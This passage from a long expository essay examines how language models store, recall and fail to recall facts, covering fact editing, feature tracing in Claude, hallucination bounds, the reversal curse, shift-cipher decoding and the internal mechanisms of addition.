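Multiplying $k_*$ by the new matrix gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $(v_* - k_*W_2)$ times $kk_*^\top / k_*k_*^\top$, which measures how much the two keys overlap. A rephrased question about the Eiffel Tower produces nearly the same key, so its answer should change too. A question about the Brandenburg Gate produces a different key, and if the two keys don't overlap at all, its answer stays the same. Meng's method also accounts for the keys the layer usually receives, which limits the damage to other facts.

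The edits mostly behaved this way, carrying over to paraphrases and leaving most unrelated facts intact, though neither result was perfect. After one edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. To predict that sentence, someone would have needed to know about both the edit and Berlin, and knowing the tower's actual location would not have helped.

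Meng and colleagues may not have found where GPT-J stores its facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later showed that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits at the places causal tracing had identified. A successful edit shows that a layer can supply the fact, but the fact may originally have been spread over several layers. Budding considers the evidence for tacit knowledge convincing but preliminary.

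### From Dallas to Austin

In a 2025 Anthropic study that didn't change any weights, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

To find out, they built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the feed-forward layers. The researchers label each feature from the texts that activate it. Single neurons are harder to label because they often take part in many unrelated tasks. They then traced which features strengthened which others on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the name of some capital, and this group and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". The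 model also used a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps.

The replacement model only approximates the real one, so the researchers tested the result on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

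A model that had only memorized a sentence about Dallas would not have switched to Sacramento. The swap is good evidence that a representation of the state helps produce the answer, and that the next step looks up the capital of whichever state is represented. It also shows how the two kinds of explanation depend on each other. The researchers had to know where in the network to intervene, and they had to know that Sacramento is the capital of California to predict the swap's effect.

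The method has large gaps. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the final position draws on "Dallas". Swapping in a place other than a US state needed a stronger push. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes.

A model that takes the shortcut might get a fact wrong even though it can recall it. For example, a model that correctly names Ankara as the capital of Turkey might still answer "Istanbul" when asked for the capital of the country containing Istanbul. It would skip the step of identifying the country because "Istanbul" has strong links to both "Turkey" and "capital". *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes tests for this type of error, in which models take a shortcut to a wrong answer although they can answer separate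 questions about the relevant facts.

### Known and unknown names

When asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologizes and explains that it can't find a record of him, rather than inventing a sport. Lindsey and colleagues traced this response to a group of features they labelled "can't answer", which are active by default whenever the text has the format of a chat. Features for unfamiliar names make the "can't answer" features more active.

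When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known person and a known answer suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

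This mechanism can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It also declined when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, whose name is less familiar.

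If this is right, invented answers should be common where a name is familiar but the particular fact is not. When asked for a capital it hasn't learned, the model should give a wrong city more often than it declines to answer, since every country has a familiar name. But these features are only part of the mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity.

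### What a birthday can teach about errors

Kalai and colleagues explain invented answers without looking inside a model. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their argument doesn't depend on the transformer, or even on next-word prediction.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. It can only learn it from the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate, from the data alone, how likely the next item is to be new. A good estimate is the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once, called the *singleton rate*. Suppose a small collection of texts mentions birthdays ten times, with eight mentions of Einstein's and one each of two other people's. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, so there is a roughly 20 percent chance that the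 next mention will concern somebody new. The rate is a share of the ten mentions, not of the three people.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues proved that with a probability of at least 99 percent a pretrained model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $s$ is the singleton rate, $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and $N$ is the number of training examples. The term $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities are from the actual frequencies. With a singleton rate of 20 percent and 100 million examples, the last two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a well-calibrated model will be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. With a million examples, this minimum falls to about 8 percent.

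The singletons matter because their number indicates how many people are missing from the data altogether, though a model with a perfect memory would get the singletons themselves right. Calibration matters because a model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a bad model of its training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since it would rescale the model's probabilities if that lowered the loss.

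Unlike birthdays, capitals each appear in the data many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) stated this limit for an earlier version of the result. It found no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to publications. Yet models do invent references, as in the Karpathy answer, even though the ImageNet paper's real authors appear in a huge number of citations. So the statistical argument fits the question about Batkin, but the misfiring features better explain the answer about Karpathy.

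*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a reason why a model can get a fact wrong even when it was in the training data. A model has limited memory, and facts are a very small fraction of all plausible statements. According to the paper, a model under these conditions will tend to accept many false statements along with the true ones. This explanation also relies on training and storage capacity, and attention plays no role in it.

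Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it hasn't done so well enough because developers want good results on tests that penalize such admissions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", while a random guess at a birthday earns a point one time in 365. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, and an answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - 9(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. If they are right, part of the explanation for a wrong birthday is a fact about how developers grade models, not about when anyone was born.

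### Facts a model stores but does not recall

Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but researchers have long known that they are less accurate on rare facts. The usual explanation was that models hadn't stored the rare facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

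Researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it an article containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. By the first test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without written reasoning, the models failed to recall 26 to 34 percent.

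The definitions account for some of this gap. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as recalling it only if it passes all four other tests. If it passed each test independently with a probability of 0.9, it would appear to store 99 percent of the facts and recall only 66 percent. The actual effect is smaller because results for the same fact are not independent. Two of the four recall tests also reverse the fact, which adds a separate difficulty. But a real gap remains, since GPT-5 recalled only 83 percent of the facts it had stored even when the question ran in the same direction as the article.

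Popularity made a large difference to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Page visits only roughly indicate how often a fact occurs in training text, which outsiders can't count for these models. Ordinary rewording mattered much less. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of phrasing.

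Written reasoning helped, although none of the questions needed several steps. With it, models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most 20 percent of those they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

Many failures happen at the start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

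One objection is that the first token gives away part of the answer, since the world has only about 200 capitals and a few letters can rule out nearly all of them. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with wrong ones that belonged to the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the correct openings with more confidence, which suggests that they could recognize the right answer. But they could rarely find it alone. When they searched through possible first characters, accuracy rose only a little, because they favored their own wrong openings.

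A model is more likely to be wrong if, at this same moment, it spreads its probability over many first tokens, so that the entropy is high. Suppose we pick one wrong and one right answer at random and, without knowing any of the facts in question, guess that the one with the higher first-token entropy is wrong. On the English tests, this guess would be correct between 60 and 85 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance.

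Developers can also train a model to recall more. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning can make a model reliably give correct answers that it previously gave only rarely, by rewarding those answers when they occur. The model learns no new facts from this. If developers do this widely, a fact's frequency in the pretraining data will become a weaker guide to whether a model gets it right.

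### A capital nobody has asked about yet

Suppose a model has never been asked about the capital of Palau, and someone wants to predict its answer. In 2006 this Pacific island country moved its government from Koror, its largest town, to tiny Ngerulmud.

Someone who knows the capital of Palau will predict that the model answers "Ngerulmud". For one of today's strongest models, that prediction is probably right, and it is more likely to be right if the model reasons in writing first. But knowing the capital doesn't help them predict how likely an error is, or what the wrong answer would be.

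Someone who also knows the texts will guess that a wrong answer would probably be "Koror". Texts from before 2006 name it as the capital, and most later texts about visiting Palau mention it far more often than Ngerulmud. They will expect small models to make this error more often. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had failed to store fell from 85 percent with one billion parameters to 23 percent with 27 billion.

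Someone who can look inside the model but knows nothing about Palau can't name either town in advance. They might predict that if the model fails, it will name a wrong town rather than apologize, because "Palau" is a familiar name. To learn more, they have to run the model on the question and measure the entropy at the first token or see which features are active. By then they can also read the answer, so the measurement mainly helps them decide whether to trust the answer.

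## Reversed facts and improbable answers

Anyone who knows that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau can also name the country whose capital is Ngerulmud, and anyone who can decode a simple cipher can decode it whatever the message says. Language models have failed at both kinds of task, and no one would have expected these failures from knowing more about the subject matter.

### Tom Cruise and his mother

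In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given her name, it couldn't name her son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It succeeded 79 percent of the time, producing 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked to name the child of each parent in those pairs, it succeeded 33 percent of the time.

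These two percentages have different denominators. The 33 percent covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the fair comparison is with 100 percent. Even that 33 percent is generous, because Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a success if any answer was correct.

According to The Decoder, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, suggested that the model fails in one direction because the training data probably describe Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother much more often than they describe Cruise as her son. This pattern in how people write could help someone predict which direction will fail. But it doesn't explain why a model needs to see both directions, when a person who has just read one of the sentences can answer either question.

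To test this without relying on unknown training data, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, always in the same order. When the description came before the name in training, the largest model supplied the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50 percent in the trained direction and zero in reverse.

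Berglund and colleagues could detect no difference between the model's probabilities for the right name and for a random name from the same list. This was more surprising than the model's answers, because one might expect training to make the right name at least slightly more likely. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts to the training data in both orders, to show that facts can be reversed, didn't help either.

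*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains why training on trillions of tokens doesn't solve the reversal curse. Most facts appear rarely, so many may occur in only one order even in a copy of the whole internet. The paper proposes training on every text both forwards and backwards, without reversing the words within names and other chosen phrases.

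### Why training fills in only one direction

During pretraining, the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise", but not "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about Pfeiffer to the model's representation of Cruise, while nothing in the loss requires its representation of Pfeiffer to change. This fits the earlier experiments on editing facts, where an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome changes what the model retrieves for the tower but not for Rome.

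Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer. The weights of their model amount to a table $W$, with a column for each word in the question and a row for each possible answer. For a question about person $s$ and relation $r$, the score of answer $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(W_{y,s} + W_{y,r}).$$

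Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the number in Alice's column and Bob's row. To answer "Who is Bob's wife?", the model uses Bob's column, which no training sentence has used. Ma and colleagues proved that Alice then gets the same score as every other wife in the data. With ten couples, the model would have at most a one in ten chance of choosing her.

They also proved that sentences with no new information can fix this. If the training data include sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", Alice gets the highest score. This happens because gradient descent tends towards the table with the smallest sum of singular values among those that give the right training answers. This sum is small when the rows are multiples of one another.

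A simplified table for one couple shows the effect. The columns stand for a question about Alice and a question about Bob, and the rows for the answers "Alice" and "Bob":

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training requires the three ones, two for the names and one for Alice's husband, and $x$ represents the reverse fact. For $x$ up to 1, the size of this table is $\sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$. The size falls from 2.24 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the smallest table includes the reverse fact. Without the sentences about names, only the bottom left number has to be 1, and the smallest table has zeros everywhere else. The actual theorem concerns differences between scores and covers any number of couples.

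The proof relies on simplifications, such as fixed attention and a vector for "wife" that is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". So Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 couples whose names they had paired at random. When the model was trained only on who each woman's husband was, it never correctly named a man's wife. When the extra sentences were added, it did so nearly half the time.

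However, the extra sentences worked only in the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", not in the plain version about names. The longer version trains the model to write "Alice" in answer to a question about a wife, so it carries more information than the theorem suggests. Accuracy also fell with longer names, from nearly 100 percent when each name was a single token, such as "34", to 10 percent when the names had three tokens, such as "Catalina".

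### Two entries for one fact

Other training methods also reduce the failure. In masked training, the software hides some words in a text and the model learns to restore them from the words on both sides. If the software hides "Tom Cruise" in the sentence about his mother, the model has to predict his name from hers.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether models could reverse facts about the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*. Ordinary next-token training left reverse accuracy near zero. With masked training, which hides words for the model to predict, accuracy reached 86 percent for BERT, an older model designed for this method, and 45 percent for an adapted Gemma 3 model. Both fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for, so the models could reverse a fact only if training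 had made them predict that name.

They then compared the internal activity for a fact with the activity for its reverse. If the model had stored a single fact that it could use in both directions, the two patterns should have been unusually close, but they were far apart. The researchers also tested whether a fixed step leads from any fact to its reverse, as the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen". They trained a probe to distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. The probe couldn't tell reversals from steps to unrelated facts in Gemma, and in BERT it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same subject.

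These results suggest that the models store "Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer" and "Pfeiffer's son is Cruise" as two separate entries. Budding's standard for tacit knowledge of a fact requires a single structure behind all the answers that depend on it, so a model with two entries could answer both questions correctly without meeting the standard. The evidence is inconclusive because the probe would not detect a nonlinear link between the entries.

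### When the fact is in the prompt

GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a fact that was in its prompt, or "in context" in *The Reversal Curse*'s terms. If the prompt contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and a question about Pfeiffer's son, a model doesn't have to find Cruise in its weights, because attention can retrieve his name from the sentence. Small models can still fail at this. According to *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 tended to prefer a wrong name even when the context stated who was whose father.

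A reasoning model can put facts into its own context by writing them down. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then used reinforcement learning to train it to recall and combine them. The trained model did well when the answer followed from several facts, each used in the direction it was learned. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded can write down both facts and conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. On some of these questions, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt.

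Pure reversals stayed hard for the model. It could not retrieve a name directly from a description, but it could guess a name, recall that person's description and check whether the two descriptions matched. This got it well above chance, but it still did much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt, because it often made mistakes when checking.

We can't learn much about today's models from the 2023 scores or from asking the original question again. According to Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, newer models probably know whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is. *The Reversal Curse* itself may be the reason, since people who write about the study put her name next to her son's, often in the order that used to be rare. A fair test now needs facts that no training text gives in reverse, like the ones Chaudhry and colleagues used.

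### A cipher that depends on the message

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode any such message, we count back 13 places from each letter, going from "a" round to "z" when necessary. This turns "b" into "o", "j" into "w" and "y" into "l", so "bjy" decodes to "owl".

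GPT-4's success nevertheless depended on how probable the message was. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on three sets of sentences in which each letter had been shifted by 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent correctly when the answers were sentences from a news site, but only 13 percent when they were improbable strings of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The third set contained the ordinary sentences with one word changed in each. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Elsewhere it turned "otters" into "others".

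McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the way models are trained. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the cipher text, and the second how probable the answer is in English. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose it has learned the cipher slightly imperfectly, and gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.05 if the word is "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The odds are then 50 to 0.9, or about 56 to 1, in favor of the wrong word. If better training reduced the 0.05 to 0.00001, the odds would be about 90 to 1 in favor of "owl".

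McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem a model was trained to solve, at what Marr called the computational level. They expect the model's behavior to reflect that problem, but they don't claim that the model performs the calculation.

They also predicted that models would do better at tasks that are common in web text. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of ordinary sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. The method is no harder with a shift of 2 than with 3, but Julius Caesar used 3, and people who write about ciphers often follow his example. Someone who knew the history of cryptography might therefore have predicted the difference.

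When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher, its answers sometimes had almost nothing to do with the input. With a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula predicts this, because when the cipher text doesn't help a model choose between answers, its choice depends only on how probable each answer is as English.

GPT-4 put 80 percent of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32 percent into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 percent. If working backwards were difficult in itself, GPT-4 should also have done clearly worse at sorting numbers in descending order.

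The account also leaves some results unexplained. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. When decoding with a shift of 2, it wrote "This decryption" where the answer began "This decision". "Decryption" is the rarer word, so its general probability can't explain the error. The output seems to have been influenced by the instructions, which mentioned a cipher.

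### The cipher and reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1. On the shift cipher, it did much better than GPT-4, but its score still fell from 92 percent for the most probable answers to 47 percent for the least probable.

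With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. In a test of forming acronyms, o1 scored 100 percent using the first letter of each word and 99.9 percent using the second, compared with 76 and 3 percent for GPT-4. A gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i".

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length. The model used more tokens to reach improbable answers, and it used far more for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones even though it got nearly all of both right. So a task can remain harder for a model even when the difference no longer shows in its accuracy.

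*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measured such preferences directly by giving three small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would find all 26 possibilities equally likely. All three models clearly favored some shifts over others. Their preferences differed, so knowing which shifts are popular with people would not be enough to predict them.

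These preferences matter less once a model can run code, because a short program can decode any shift without favoring "own" over "owl". McCoy and colleagues suggested this remedy in 2024, and chatbots now commonly have the tools for it. Predicting a chatbot's answer to a cipher today therefore depends first on knowing whether it will write a program.

### The transformer or the training objective

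GPT-3, GPT-4 and the Llama models are all transformers that learned by predicting the next token, so either the architecture or the training objective could cause the reversal curse. We can separate the two by looking at transformers trained with a different objective.

Early evidence suggested that the reversal curse comes from the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained with a different objective. On one of the reversal tasks, GLM scored about 80 percent and Llama scored zero. More recent masked diffusion models, which produce text by filling in blanks over several steps, are also transformers, but they learn by restoring hidden tokens and are less prone to the reversal curse.

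In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that the training objective is only part of the reason. Masked training on "Alice's child is Bob" teaches the model to fill the blank in "___'s child is Bob". The reverse question, "Bob's parent is ___", also requires predicting Alice from Bob, but the blank comes after Bob instead of before. The objective alone doesn't explain why learning the first should help with the second.

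Their explanation lies in how the transformer represents position. In a model with one layer, Bob at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\, Y_{\text{Alice},\,\text{Bob}}$$

to the score for Alice at blank $i$. Here $Y$ measures how strongly Bob points to Alice, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that the blank pays to Bob. In many modern transformers, position affects only the attention. Training on one word order then raises a value of $Y$ that the model can use in the other order too. In older designs, which add a position vector to each token's own vector, what Bob contributes also depends on where he stands.

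Jeon and colleagues tested this by training one-layer masked models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. They changed nothing but the method of encoding position. RoPE, the most common method today, rotates the query and key vectors, while ALiBi adds a term to the attention score that depends on distance. For sequences of ten tokens, the accuracies in percent were:

| Position encoding | Trained order | Reversed order |
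|---|---|---|
| Learned position vectors | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 99.8 |

A one-layer GPT-2-style model trained to predict the next token scored 99.8 percent in the trained order and zero in reverse. That model also differed in attending only to earlier tokens, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference in scores. The table does isolate the effect of position encoding, and it shows that this architectural detail can determine whether masked training nearly solves the problem or barely helps.

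This doesn't contradict the finding of two entries per fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared predicting Bob from Alice with predicting Alice from Bob, whereas Jeon and colleagues explain how a model can reuse what it has learned about predicting Alice from Bob when the word order changes. A masked model could store the two directions separately and still use each in several sentence patterns.

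Large diffusion models still make mistakes on reversed facts. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on sentences of the form "A's parent is B". LLaDA then answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92 percent of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 47 percent of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 25 percent. It answered "Whose child is A?" correctly only 24 percent of the time, even though the answer is the same as for "Who is A's parent?", so part of the problem is unfamiliar wording rather than reversal. The parents and children were also real people, so LLaDA's earlier training data may already have included some of these facts in either order.

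The reversal curse fits badly into Nardo's division, which separates the dataset from the architecture and training algorithm. Two transformers trained on the same sentence can differ in whether they can reverse it, because one learned to predict the next token and the other to fill in blanks. Someone who had studied only the dataset or only attention would miss this. McCoy and colleagues instead divide the causes into the training task, the training data and the architecture.

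This is a good reason to treat training-level explanation as a separate kind. "The model learned to predict what comes next in web text" accounts for failures on both Tom Cruise and ciphers, and it suggests what would reduce them. Yet it isn't a fact about either subject, and it doesn't describe the computation that produces a particular answer. The results for o1 also support treating it separately, since further training on a different objective removed most of the gap between common and rare tasks.

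The training objective has a mixed record as a basis for prediction. McCoy and colleagues derived their hypotheses from the objective and then tested them. The reversal curse follows from the same objective, but members of Berglund's team came across it while working on another project, and the explanations came later. The size of an effect also can't be predicted from the objective, as the different position encodings show.

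To predict from training how a model will handle a new question, we can ask which words usually come first in text. Texts that mention Ngerulmud often go on to say that it is the capital of Palau, while many texts about Palau never mention Ngerulmud. We should therefore expect a model to answer "Which country has Ngerulmud as its capital?" more reliably than "What is the capital of Palau?", although both questions concern the same fact.

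## Adding two numbers

If you ask a language model for 36 + 59, it will almost certainly answer 95, because 36 and 59 add up to 95. This world-level explanation is better than the one for France's capital because sums never change, few texts get them wrong, and one rule covers them all. So anyone who can add can predict the model's answer to every sum the model can do.

We can't tell from the explanation which sums those are. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, the open model from the fact-editing experiments, on sums of two numbers below 100. It got 80.5 percent right. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested it on numbers up to 300, with a simpler prompt, and it got 23 percent right. The rules of arithmetic are the same in both ranges, so they can't explain the drop in accuracy.

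### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 immediately, it used parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. The researchers traced these paths with the same method as in the Dallas example. The model did not recall a memorized answer of 95 or use the column method that children learn at school.

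On the first path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. This path works like a memorized table of one-digit sums. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Neither path has to carry a 1, because the last digit corrects any estimate that is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, so the answer would be wrong by 10. This is a simplification, because the paths raise the scores of many numbers at once and don't pick the nearest one.

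To test the account, the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, so the last digit changed and the tens digit stayed the same, as we would expect if the paths are separate. We could predict from the mechanism which digit would change, but not reliably what it would change to. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91.

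The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts that contain no written sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The model predicted the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, though the output alone looks like a recalled fact. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

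Anthropic does not report how much of the model's addition these paths account for. It says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

### Heuristics and a helix

Nikankin and colleagues studied how four open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) add, subtract, multiply and divide. To find which parts of a model affect the answer, they replaced each part's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, about 1.5 percent of the neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for each operation.

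Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. On 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, though none of them singles it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

The parts identified in Llama 3 8B preserved 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. This figure covers only problems the model got right, so it doesn't show how well the account explains mistakes. Of the important neurons, 91 percent matched a pattern, though an overlap of 60 percent was enough to count as a match. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that type should help with by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent.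 The drop wasn't larger because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how a model represents a single number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the internal activity for a number $n$ follows

$$\text{helix}(n) = C\,\Big[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \dots\Big]^\top, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

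where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry places the number on a line, and each pair of cosine and sine places it on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix.

On this account, the model adds by moving around the circles like a clock hand. On the circle with ten positions, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and moving 9 places forward from 6 leads to 5. On the circle with a hundred positions, moving 59 places forward from 36 leads to 95.

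Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserting the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for that number. They also replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with values from a similar formula, which kept about 75 percent of the performance. They could not determine how the model combines the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95.

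One study describes an algorithm and the other finds none, but much of this apparent contradiction comes from the level of detail. It can't be explained simply by the choice of models, because both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron that reads the circle with ten positions will respond to every sum ending in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic for that pattern. A neuron that mainly reads the line will look like a heuristic for a range. The two paths in Claude divide the work in a similar way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* likewise found that slowly repeating features approximate the size of the answer, while quickly repeating ones determine properties such as whether it is even.

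Researchers still disagree about whether language models add mainly by one method. Llama 3.1 8B got 98 percent of the sums right, far more than the other two models, yet the helix for the answer explains its activity less well than theirs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods, which would be closer to what Nikankin and colleagues describe.

None of these accounts includes a carry, and researchers have had trouble finding one. *MIB* (2025) tested Llama for an internal signal that the units add up to ten or more. A signal appeared in the middle layers, but it was probably just the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the test problems. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) took the activity responsible for the tens digit in 347 + 482 and inserted it into 347 + 231. An answer of 528 would mean that only the tens digit had transferred, while 628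 would mean that the carry had too. The paper presents its results as further evidence that each digit has a separate circuit.

### Which sums go wrong

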